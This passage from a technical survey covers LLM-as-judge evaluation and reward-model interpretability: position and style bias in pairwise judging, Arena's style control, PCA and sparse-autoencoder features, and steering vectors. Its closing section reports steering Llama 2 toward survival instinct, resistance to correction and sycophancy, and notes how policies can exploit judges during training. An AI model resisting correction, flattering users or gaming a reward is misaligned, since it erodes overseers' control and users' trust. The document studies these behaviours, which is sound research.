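Naming the winner helped GPT-4o and hurt the smaller judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge needs to be fairly capable to make use of the second response. The dataset also matters. On MT-Bench, the Mistral judge did better when it scored both responses together (80.4 compared with 74.0).

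Other studies find that small judges benefit from comparison. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small models were close to guessing when they assessed one chain of reasoning at a time, but their pairwise judgments were stable. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 language varieties, gave judges the same five-point rubric whether they saw one response or both. Seeing both improved preference accuracy by up to 18.0%, and three graded examples in the prompt didn't make up for the missing second response.

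*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between separate scoring and direct comparison in how well LLM judges agreed with people. Many judges gave every response the same score, so their scores couldn't be used to compare responses. When the scores varied, separate scoring could agree with people more closely than direct comparison. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B had an agreement of 0.353 with separate scores and 0.245 with direct comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

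### When the responses trade places

A transformer receives each token's position, so A followed by B is a different input from B followed by A. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a test in which chatbots won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first. That is more than the median improvement of about 7 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons Anand collected. A researcher who always puts the new system first could report an improvement that comes entirely from the order.

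PairRanker and its forerunner, *PairReranker* (2022), shuffle the order of the candidates during training. Shuffling discourages position bias but can't rule it out. PairRanker scores both candidates with the same small network, but this doesn't guarantee antisymmetry, because the markers' vectors also depend on position and reversing the input doesn't simply exchange them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss of their reward difference model f:

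f(x, A, A)² and (f(x, A, B) + f(x, B, A))².

The first term is zero if a response ties with itself, and the second is zero if swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin. Together they raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.5%. They reduce violations of these two properties but don't eliminate the possibility of them.

As with concatenation, taking half the difference between the margins in the two orders guarantees that swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result. Here the whole model has to run twice, whereas in *ReinDriveGen* only the small network on top does. Suppose a judge adds 3 to the margin of whichever response comes first, and A is really better by 0.2. The margin is 3.2 in favor of A when A comes first and 2.8 in favor of B when B comes first, so half the difference is the correct 0.2. The verdicts alone would look like a tie, because the judge picks the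 first response both times.

Accuracy averaged over both orders can also obscure order effects. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a pair counts as exactly 50% correct in this average if the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped. A judge that is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10% and inconsistent on 30% therefore averages 75%. A judge that is right in both orders on 75% of pairs and wrong in both on 25% has the same average, even though its verdicts never depend on the order.

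A stricter measure, position-consistent accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that guesses independently each time would score 25%. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, also used this standard in training, rewarding a judge only when both verdicts were correct. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, their eight-billion-parameter judge scored 42.0%, up from 32.3% for the model they started with. They also used the same 22,000 pairs to train a judge that scores one response at a time, so order can't affect it. This judge had higher position-consistent accuracy than the pairwise version.

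### The cost of comparing every pair

A joint encoder needs a separate run for each of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons among K responses, or two runs to cover both orders, and each run is longer because it contains two responses. Suppose a 100-token prompt has ten responses of 500 tokens each. Scoring them separately means processing 6,000 tokens. *RewardAnything* (2025) counts 45 comparisons for a group of ten. Running them all would mean processing 49,500 tokens, or 99,000 in both orders.

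Developers can reduce this computation in several ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that comparing only monoBERT's top 20 passages gave nearly the best results and took about 40% more time than monoBERT alone, whereas comparing the top 50 more than tripled the number of model runs. For the same number of runs, comparing every pair in a short list worked better than comparing each passage in a longer list with a random sample of the others.

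PairRanker can also run a simple knockout, comparing the current winner with each remaining candidate in turn. With 11 candidates, this takes 10 comparisons instead of 55. But when preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend on the order of comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C wins if the knockout starts with A against B, but A wins if it starts with B against C. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found inconsistencies of this kind in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

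Comparing each of K responses with the same baseline takes only K runs, and each margin serves as a score. However, the scores depend on the baseline. A response might look good only because the baseline is weak on one point.

The amount of computation matters most in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes a group of responses to every prompt. *Think Before You Score* therefore uses comparisons to train its reward model and separate scores to train the image generator. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach for text, training a judge on pairs in which only one response meets a criterion and then using it to assess one response at a time. On the paper's test set, the judge beat the best untrained frontier judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, by 11.8 points.

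### Does side-by-side reading exaggerate style?

The main objection to joint reading is that it draws attention to every difference, including those that shouldn't count. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compare this to interviewing two candidates for a research engineer job together, where the interviewer may choose the more fluent speaker over the better engineer.

They tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar and 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes results on the adversarial pairs for PREPAIR, their proposed remedy.

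| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, joint | Adversarial, PREPAIR | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 54.23 | 75.70 | 87.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 78.06 | 91.90 | 96.09 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 80.88 | 88.55 | 95.81 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 86.21 | 90.22 | 93.85 |

Every judge was less accurate with joint reading on the adversarial pairs and more accurate with it on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% accuracy on the adversarial pairs is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the impressive response misled it. Joint reading lowered accuracy on these pairs by 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, which suggests that more capable judges may be less vulnerable.

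With PREPAIR, the judge first analyzes each response without seeing the other, then reads both responses and both analyses before choosing. In a control condition, the judge wrote the same kind of analyses with both responses in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.23% with PREPAIR but only 37.62% in the control condition, so analyzing the responses separately helped that model. GPT-4o scored the same in both conditions. On the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy from 67.90% to 65.34% for GPT-4 and from 67.20% to 64.10% for GPT-4o mini.

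Tripathi and colleagues tested the objection more directly by changing the style of a response and checking whether the verdict changed. They took pairs of model answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench and recorded which answer a judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave facts and errors alone. The judge either compared the two answers directly, with the results from both orders combined, or scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The table gives the percentage of flips, where the judge switched to preferring the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

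| Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8.9 | 32.3 |

The overall rates were about 35% for comparisons and 9% for separate scores, and the three styles had almost the same effect. Larger judges weren't consistently more robust, unlike in Jeong and colleagues' results.

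Some of the 35% may not reflect a bias toward assertiveness. The test has no control in which the rewrite changes the wording but not the style, so it can't separate the effect of assertiveness from the ordinary instability of verdicts in close comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small GPT judges often changed their verdicts on repeated comparisons when their separate scores for the responses were almost equal. A strong model's rewrite might also improve an old, clumsy answer, and preferring the rewrite would then be reasonable.

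The 9% could also be low because a seven-point scale is too coarse to show small changes. In a second dataset, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, so a tie was the right answer. Scoring the responses separately produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparing them directly produced one in only 2% to 7%. But a judge that gives most responses the same score would also do well on this test, even if it missed real differences between them.

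Another of their experiments makes that explanation less likely. They paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three of them, then made the worse response more assertive. The two largest judges ranked the pairs about as accurately as before when they scored each response separately, but their accuracy in direct comparisons dropped sharply when the worse response broke only one or two instructions. The separate scores therefore reflected real errors even when the worse response was more assertive. However, a program can check whether a response follows these instructions, and judging whether an essay is insightful may be different.

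### Accuracy on ordinary pairs, and newer judges

The findings on ordinary and adversarial pairs are compatible. If joint reading makes a judge more sensitive to all differences, it will help when the better response is at least as polished as the other, and hurt when the worse response is more polished. The gain on ordinary pairs may matter more than the loss on adversarial ones in a one-time evaluation of responses that nobody has tuned to the judge. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the language model learns whatever earns a reward, which can turn ordinary pairs into adversarial ones. Zhang, Fan and colleagues argue the opposite for their driving videos. They say separate scores are easier to exploit because training magnifies tiny differences between them. Their evidence that pairwise rewards do better is a set of example images.

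Newer studies support both sides. Anand examined how well judges agree on which chatbots are better. Let V be how much the chatbots' average scores vary, and D how much judges disagree about particular chatbots beyond being generally strict or lenient. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can't exceed

V / (V + D),

because more questions can't reduce D. For separate scoring by six current judges, this ceiling ranged from 0.798 to 0.929 across four sets of questions. For direct comparison in both orders, it was 0.986, so a single judge was enough. But judges who share a weakness for assertive answers would also agree with one another, so high reliability doesn't answer the objection about style.

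*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that listen to speech, supports the objection. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, one judge's separate scores barely changed, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069, where 0.5 would mean indifference. Other judges gave mixed results or many ties, so this isn't a general bias against silence. Direct comparison also revealed preferences for louder clips that were often weak in separate scores. None of these newer studies repeats Tripathi and colleagues' rewriting test with a frontier judge from 2026, so we don't know whether the 35% flip rate still applies.

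### Looking for the reason in a joint vector

The vector from which a joint encoder computes its margin can contain facts about the comparison that neither response's embedding contains, such as that the two derivations disagree on one line and B's version of that line is wrong. Researchers could test for such a fact by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the vector. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on new pairs, the vector contains that information.

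Even if a probe finds information in a judge's vector, that information may not have decided the verdict. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose. These were written explanations, not internal vectors, but a probe could mislead in the same way by finding a flaw in the vector that the judge ignored when choosing.

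A joint vector is also harder to separate into a part from each response than a difference vector. When a researcher edits B, a difference vector changes only through B's embedding, since A's stays fixed. In a joint encoder, the same edit can change any entry of the vector, and no entry depends on A or B alone. Difference vectors also add up, so (A − B) + (B − C) = A − C, where each letter stands for a response's embedding. Joint vectors have no such rule, so a researcher can infer little about the third comparison from the first two.

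Running both orders restores part of this structure. Write h(A, B) for the joint vector with A first, and suppose the margin is a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, w · h(A, B) + c. Half the difference between the margins in the two orders is then

w · ½[h(A, B) − h(B, A)].

The constant cancels, and the vector in the brackets reverses its sign when A and B swap places, just as a difference vector does. The margin again splits into one contribution per entry, but the entries are still hard to name. In a difference vector of known features, −2 can mean that A is 200 words shorter, which anyone can check by counting the words in each response. An entry of the joint version might stand for "the response with the wrong number on the disputed line", which is undefined for either response on its own.

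## Splitting difference vectors into features people can name

The difference vector between two responses' embeddings has thousands of entries with no obvious meaning. To learn why responses win, researchers therefore describe the difference with a short list of named features and measure how well each one predicts the winner. They can choose the features by hand or use an algorithm to find them.

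### Style control on a chatbot leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) may vote for an answer because it is long or nicely formatted. In 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry model that gives each chatbot a strength β. Style control adds a weighted sum of style differences to the margin:

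m(A, B) = β_A − β_B + γ · z(A, B),

where β_A is the strength of the chatbot that wrote A, z(A, B) lists the style differences and γ lists their weights. One logistic regression on all the votes estimates the strengths and the weights together.

LMSYS chose four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The difference in each feature f is

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

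rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

Suppose one chatbot beats another 60% of the time, a margin of 0.41, and its answers are always longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so length accounts for 0.25 of the margin. The remaining 0.16 means the chatbot would win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

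The weights depend on which other features are in the regression.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Lists look more than three times as important when length is left out of the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The estimated effect of any named feature can likewise include the effect of something the analyst left out.

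With both kinds of control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar regression to an automated judge. The adjusted results agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, and making a model wordier raised its score less.

The site has since added more features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* counts emojis and uses a language model to label each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors had asked for a roast. The value of a tone therefore depends on the request, which a fixed weight for each tone can't express. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the regression also has two features for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for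 an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of chatbots from the same company as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies.

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. If a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, the regression may attribute some of the explanation's benefit to length. Controlling for length would then lower the score of a chatbot that explains its answers well. A regression on chosen features also can't reveal a preference for a feature that nobody thought to include.

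### Directions in which the responses vary most

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without anyone naming them in advance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to preference data in three steps.

1. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.
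2. PCA finds the direction in which these difference vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
3. Each direction w becomes a separate scorer, with r(x, A) = w · φ(x, A), where φ is the embedding.

A model with 2,048 numbers per embedding yields 2,048 scorers. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so a scorer might reward humor or penalize it, and someone has to check which.

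A direction of high variance need not be a reason for anyone's choice. Suppose the correct answer wins in each of these four pairs.

| Pair | Correctness, chosen minus rejected | Length, chosen minus rejected (hundreds of words) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 |

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average difference, here (1, 0), which leaves no variation in correctness. The first component is therefore length, which predicts the winner half the time, and correctness comes last even though it predicts the winner every time. Length still comes first without the subtraction, because its average squared difference is 6.5, compared with only 1 for correctness.

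PCA makes little use of the labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair flips the sign of every entry in the difference vector, but PCA works with squares and products of the entries, which stay the same. The labels can affect the components only through the average that PCA subtracts.

Luo and colleagues argue that preference training should nevertheless lead to something like a principal component. They assume that the average difference is zero, approximate the gradient for small margins and arrive at

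Σw = (2λ / c) w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and c is a constant they leave unspecified. Principal components do satisfy an equation of this form. But c is the slope of 1 − σ(t) at t = 0, which is −1/4, so the right side is −8λw. A covariance matrix can't stretch a vector by a negative factor, so the only solution is w = 0. Once the average difference between winners and losers is gone, the best linear scorer under this loss gives every response the same score. The case for the method therefore has to rest on its results.

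Luo and colleagues ran PCA on about 550,000 pairs and tested the first 100 components on categories such as humor and scientific rigor. With embeddings from a two-billion-parameter reward model, one component picked the preferred response in 96.4% of the humor pairs, compared with 69.0% for a single scorer trained on the same data. Choosing the best of 100 components after seeing the test results inflates such figures. With a little over 80 pairs per category, the best of 100 independent random guessers would reach about 64%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 96.4%. But the same component also tied for best on user-friendliness, so "humor" may be the wrong name for it. The team did not examine the components by hand to see what each represents.

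They also combined the 100 scorers to suit a particular taste. For each category, they weighted each scorer in proportion to exp(−loss), where the loss is its average error on five labeled pairs from that category. The table shows average accuracy over five categories.

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One trained scorer, no adaptation | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| 100 random directions (uniform) | 0.848 | 0.823 |
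| 100 random directions (Gaussian) | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| 100 principal components | 0.900 | 0.931 |

Principal components did best with both models. But with Gemma, one set of random directions achieved about 70% of their improvement over the single scorer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many different scorers and five examples of the desired taste, which the single scorer did not have.

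### A sparse autoencoder trained on differences

To find features that a person can describe, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between two response embeddings. This difference predicted labels better than concatenating the embeddings did. An encoder turns its 1,536 entries into 32 features and sets all but about four to zero. A decoder then approximates the original difference from those four. Training minimizes the error in this approximation, so the features have to capture the most common ways two responses differ. The training loss also includes the error from using only the first eight features, which encourages these to be broad and leaves finer distinctions to the rest.

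Autoencoders used to study the inner workings of language models often have tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that adding more features to an autoencoder for difference vectors mostly produced near-duplicates, because responses to the same prompt differ in relatively few ways.

They also had to let features take negative values. Most sparse autoencoders replace negative values with zero, which makes sense for a single text, where a feature is either present or absent. In a comparison, a feature can be stronger in A, stronger in B or equally strong in both. If an emoji feature could only be positive, a zero might mean that neither response has emojis or that B has more. In practice, such autoencoders learned one feature for "more emojis in A" and another for "more emojis in B". When the sign is kept, +2 means more of the feature in A, −2 means more in B and 0 means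 no notable difference.

The cutoff applies to the difference between two responses, so these features don't give each response a score of its own. Suppose a feature counts only if its size is at least 1. If response A has 0.6 more of it than B, and B has 0.6 more than C, the feature is off in both comparisons, but it is on, with a value of 1.2, when A is compared with C.

To name a feature, the team gives a language model five response pairs with high values for that feature and asks what distinguishes the two responses. It repeats this with different pairs to get five candidate names. A second model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges whether each name applies more to A, more to B or to neither. A name's *fidelity* is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The team keeps the name with the highest fidelity if that correlation is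 statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

This check rules out names unrelated to the feature, but it isn't very strict. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Movva and colleagues report that most names do well on larger datasets, and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values before relying on any name.

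### Measurable and expressed preferences

The steps so far use only the responses, not the labels. Movva and colleagues call the resulting features *measurable preferences* because they are differences that a dataset could be used to measure a preference about. If the two responses in every pair are both secular or both traditional, we can't learn which outlook annotators prefer, however many labels we collect.

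How responses differ depends on where they come from, as the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show. Annotators for both received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values. These differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice or the environment. A developer can check how responses differ before paying anyone to label them.

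*Expressed preferences* are the features that predict which response annotators chose. For each feature j, the team fits

P(A wins) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the feature's signed value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit just because it goes with longer answers. The team then converts the result into a change in win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B has more, at equal length. On LMArena, 22 features had names that passed the fidelity check, and seven of them predicted votes. Headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points even with length held constant.

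All the features together, with four active per pair, had an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. They therefore captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The gap varied widely by dataset. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, but on HH-RLHF the features scored only 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the feature list for HH-RLHF leaves out most of what makes its labels predictable.

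The match rates with annotators' own explanations mentioned earlier, 60.4% compared with 33.3% for inactive features, come from 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment. A language model judged the matches and was told to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for a list would match a feature for lists even if that feature predicted that lists lose. The figures therefore show that the features often identify what annotators were thinking about, but not that they correctly predict whether annotators liked it.

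The features can also show where annotators disagree. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of lists was the least popular feature overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred it. Giving individual annotators their own weight for this one feature, based on up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by as much as 1.1 points.

### Refusals, relabeling and a rival method

Refusing a request had the strongest effect on LMArena, a 31-point penalty. The team read the pairs with the highest values and found that the refused requests were often for sexual or otherwise toxic content, and that visitors usually chose the response that complied.

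Because each feature has a value for every pair, the team could find the votes responsible. They reversed the labels of only the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Any change in accuracy on other subjects was within the margin of error. Reversing these labels also changed LMArena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points.

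Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain the choices. For each of five datasets, they took the top ten features from each method and counted how many significantly predicted the labels in a regression that included all ten and length. Across the datasets, 43 of the 50 sparse features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21.

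Overlapping features do worse on this test, which puts broad principles such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity" at a disadvantage. The test doesn't measure which list predicts labels more accurately overall. Inverse Constitutional AI missed visitors' dislike of refusals, which an auditor would want to know about. But on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of the sparse ones. Each method seems to find some features that the other misses.

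### Starting from reasons written by a model

A sparse autoencoder finds a direction first, and a language model names it afterward. Wojtowicz and colleagues name the feature first and then find its direction. Their method starts with a collection of options, such as films or responses, and needs no data on human choices to find the directions.

1. It samples pairs of options, some with similar embeddings and some with very different ones.
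2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each side of every pair.
3. The model groups these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options, for example by saying which film has more emotional depth. A Bradley-Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts those scores.

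The names are readable from the start, but the embedding may not contain directions that match them. The team measured *coverage*, the share of the variation between options that lies along the named directions. Coverage was 15.1% for moral dilemmas, 14.6% for films and 17.2% for wines, but only 6.2% for responses from language models. For those responses, 15 principal components would have covered about seven times as much. The named dimensions for those responses, which included conciseness, structure and clarity, also overlapped more than those for the other subjects.

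Dimensions with low coverage may still predict preferences well, since people may not care about most of the variation. But the team's human experiments were on moral dilemmas and films, so we don't know how well the dimensions for language model responses predict people's choices.

The experiments had 450 participants for dilemmas and 449 for films. One group in each only made choices, and the gains over random directions reported earlier (8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films) come from these groups.

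The other groups also corrected the model. After each choice, they read three statements about what the choice seemed to reveal about their tastes. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, while others could change its strength on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The team combined the corrections into a set of suggested weights θ̄ and chose the final weights θ to minimize

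choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The last term pulls the weights toward what the participant said, and μ sets how strongly. The table compares this model with one that used the same named directions but no corrections. Participants also compared the two models' written summaries of their tastes on a six-point scale, where a positive average favors the model with corrections.

| Experiment | Type of correction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for its summary |
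|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Participants who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the summary based on their corrections, although the corrections did not improve accuracy (it fell by 0.7 points, which is within the range of chance). They may have liked reading back statements they had just approved. The comparison is inexact because the summaries used settings fixed before the experiment, while the accuracy figures used settings tuned afterward. Still, the result suggests that people's approval of an explanation should not be treated as evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

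The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. The gap between the models with and without corrections narrowed as participants made more choices.

### Finding features in each response before comparing

Other researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to each response separately. This lets the model score a single response, as reinforcement learning requires. It also means that any feature combining several properties exists before the subtraction.

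In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the reward model is called SARM. The team trained an autoencoder on a language model's internal vectors for 50 million passages of general text. They then placed the encoder halfway up the language model, removed the layers above it and added one weight per feature. The score is

r(x, A) = w₁z₁(A) + w₂z₂(A) + … + w_M z_M(A),

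where z_i(A) is the strength of feature i in response A. The margin is therefore a weighted sum of a difference vector's entries, and here the entries have names. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, there are about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active in a response.

A feature that GPT-4o labeled as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, and one it labeled as ethical considerations had a positive weight. But the three published examples for the ethical feature include a polite closing with no ethical content, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so the feature may partly reward courtesy.

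The weights make the model easy to adjust. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised scores for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed scores elsewhere. The structure didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version whose encoder started from random numbers.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts with features of single responses, but uses the labels to select them. It calculates how often each feature is active in chosen and in rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the language model's internal space. SparseRM measures how far a response's internal vector points along each of the 256 directions, and a small neural network turns these measurements into a score.

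The table shows accuracy in percent on two safety datasets and one on truthfulness, for different inputs to the scoring network.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Selected directions scored 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than random ones, which have no meaning. As with the principal components, good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's features are the annotators' reasons. The feature strengths, which are the most readable input, did about as well as random directions. SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM because its neural network can combine the 256 measurements in ways that a list of weights can't describe.

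In another test, though, Liu and colleagues used the scorers to filter training data written by a language model, and SparseRM produced slightly better results on all three datasets than the scorer with the full internal vector. They suggest that SparseRM's selected directions change less when the text comes from a new source.

### A feature can predict the winner without being the reason

All of these methods look for features that vary between responses or go along with winning, but a feature can do either without causing a response to win. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point drop in win rate. The annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly.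 Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about renewable energy for web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

Length can mislead in the same way when nobody controls for it. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares features of 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers. The median length was 1,211 words for the high-reward answers and 453 for the low-reward ones. A feature more common in the high-reward group might track sound reasoning, length, or whether the answer was finished. SparseRM selects features by comparing frequencies in a similar way and doesn't adjust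 for length.

Features related to style are especially hard to interpret. *DSPA* (2026), which edits sparse features to change how a language model writes, found that the features linked to preference mostly concerned tone, hedging and other conversational habits, and few concerned specific content. Annotators may care about these habits, or better answers may just tend to be written in a certain tone. These methods would find the same features in either case.

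Two of the experiments above did include an intervention, but on a model. Changing a weight in SARM shows what that feature contributes to SARM's score, and reversing the refusal labels shows what a reward model learns from them. Neither experiment shows what caused the original annotators' choices. Finding that out would require people to judge edited responses.

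## Using pairs that differ in one respect to test a reason

Two responses that a model writes independently usually differ in many ways at once, so a feature can predict the winner without being the reason it won. A contrast pair avoids this because its two texts differ in only one chosen respect. In the running example, B is wrong, is 300 words long and has a list. If someone corrects the error in B but keeps its length and list, the corrected copy minus B is (1, 0, 0). Of the three annotators, one wanted correct answers, one wanted short answers and one wanted no lists, and each had an 88% chance of choosing A over B. Given B and its corrected copy, the annotator who wants correct answers still has an 88% chance of choosing the corrected copy, but the other two have no preference.

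Researchers use such pairs to study the vectors inside a language model and to test what changes a reward model's score.

### Averaging the differences between activations

Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer an activation. To find out how a language model represents a behavior such as flattery, a researcher can collect many contrast pairs and compute the *difference of means*:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)].

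Here n is the number of pairs, p is the prompt, c⁺ and c⁻ are completions with and without the behavior, and a is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Averaging preserves a difference that every pair shares and shrinks toward zero those that vary at random from pair to pair.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs that differ by a single letter. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, with "A" appended to one copy and "B" to the other. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where A means yes and B means no. Suppose an activation had just two entries, one for the behavior and one for the letter. Subtracting the activation for the answer without the behavior from the activation for the answer with it gives (1, 1) when A shows the behavior and (1, −1) when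 B does. If each case makes up half the questions, the average difference is (1, 0) and the letter cancels. If A always showed the behavior, the average would be (1, 1), which partly represents the letter.

Contrastive activation addition then adds a multiple of v to the activations at every token after the prompt. This tests the vector, because a vector that represents a behavior should increase that behavior when added and reduce it when subtracted. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 assigns to the answer that shows the behavior, on 50 new questions for each behavior.

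| Behavior | v subtracted | No change | v added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed half of the test, since adding it slightly lowered the probability. It could work better in free text, where adding twice the vector made the seven-billion-parameter model call eating only dessert a great idea. Larger multiples made the writing worse, which limits how much of the vector anyone can add.

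### How often the direction is wrong

Averages like these can hide many failures. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 36 behaviors with the smaller Llama 2 model. Adding the vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

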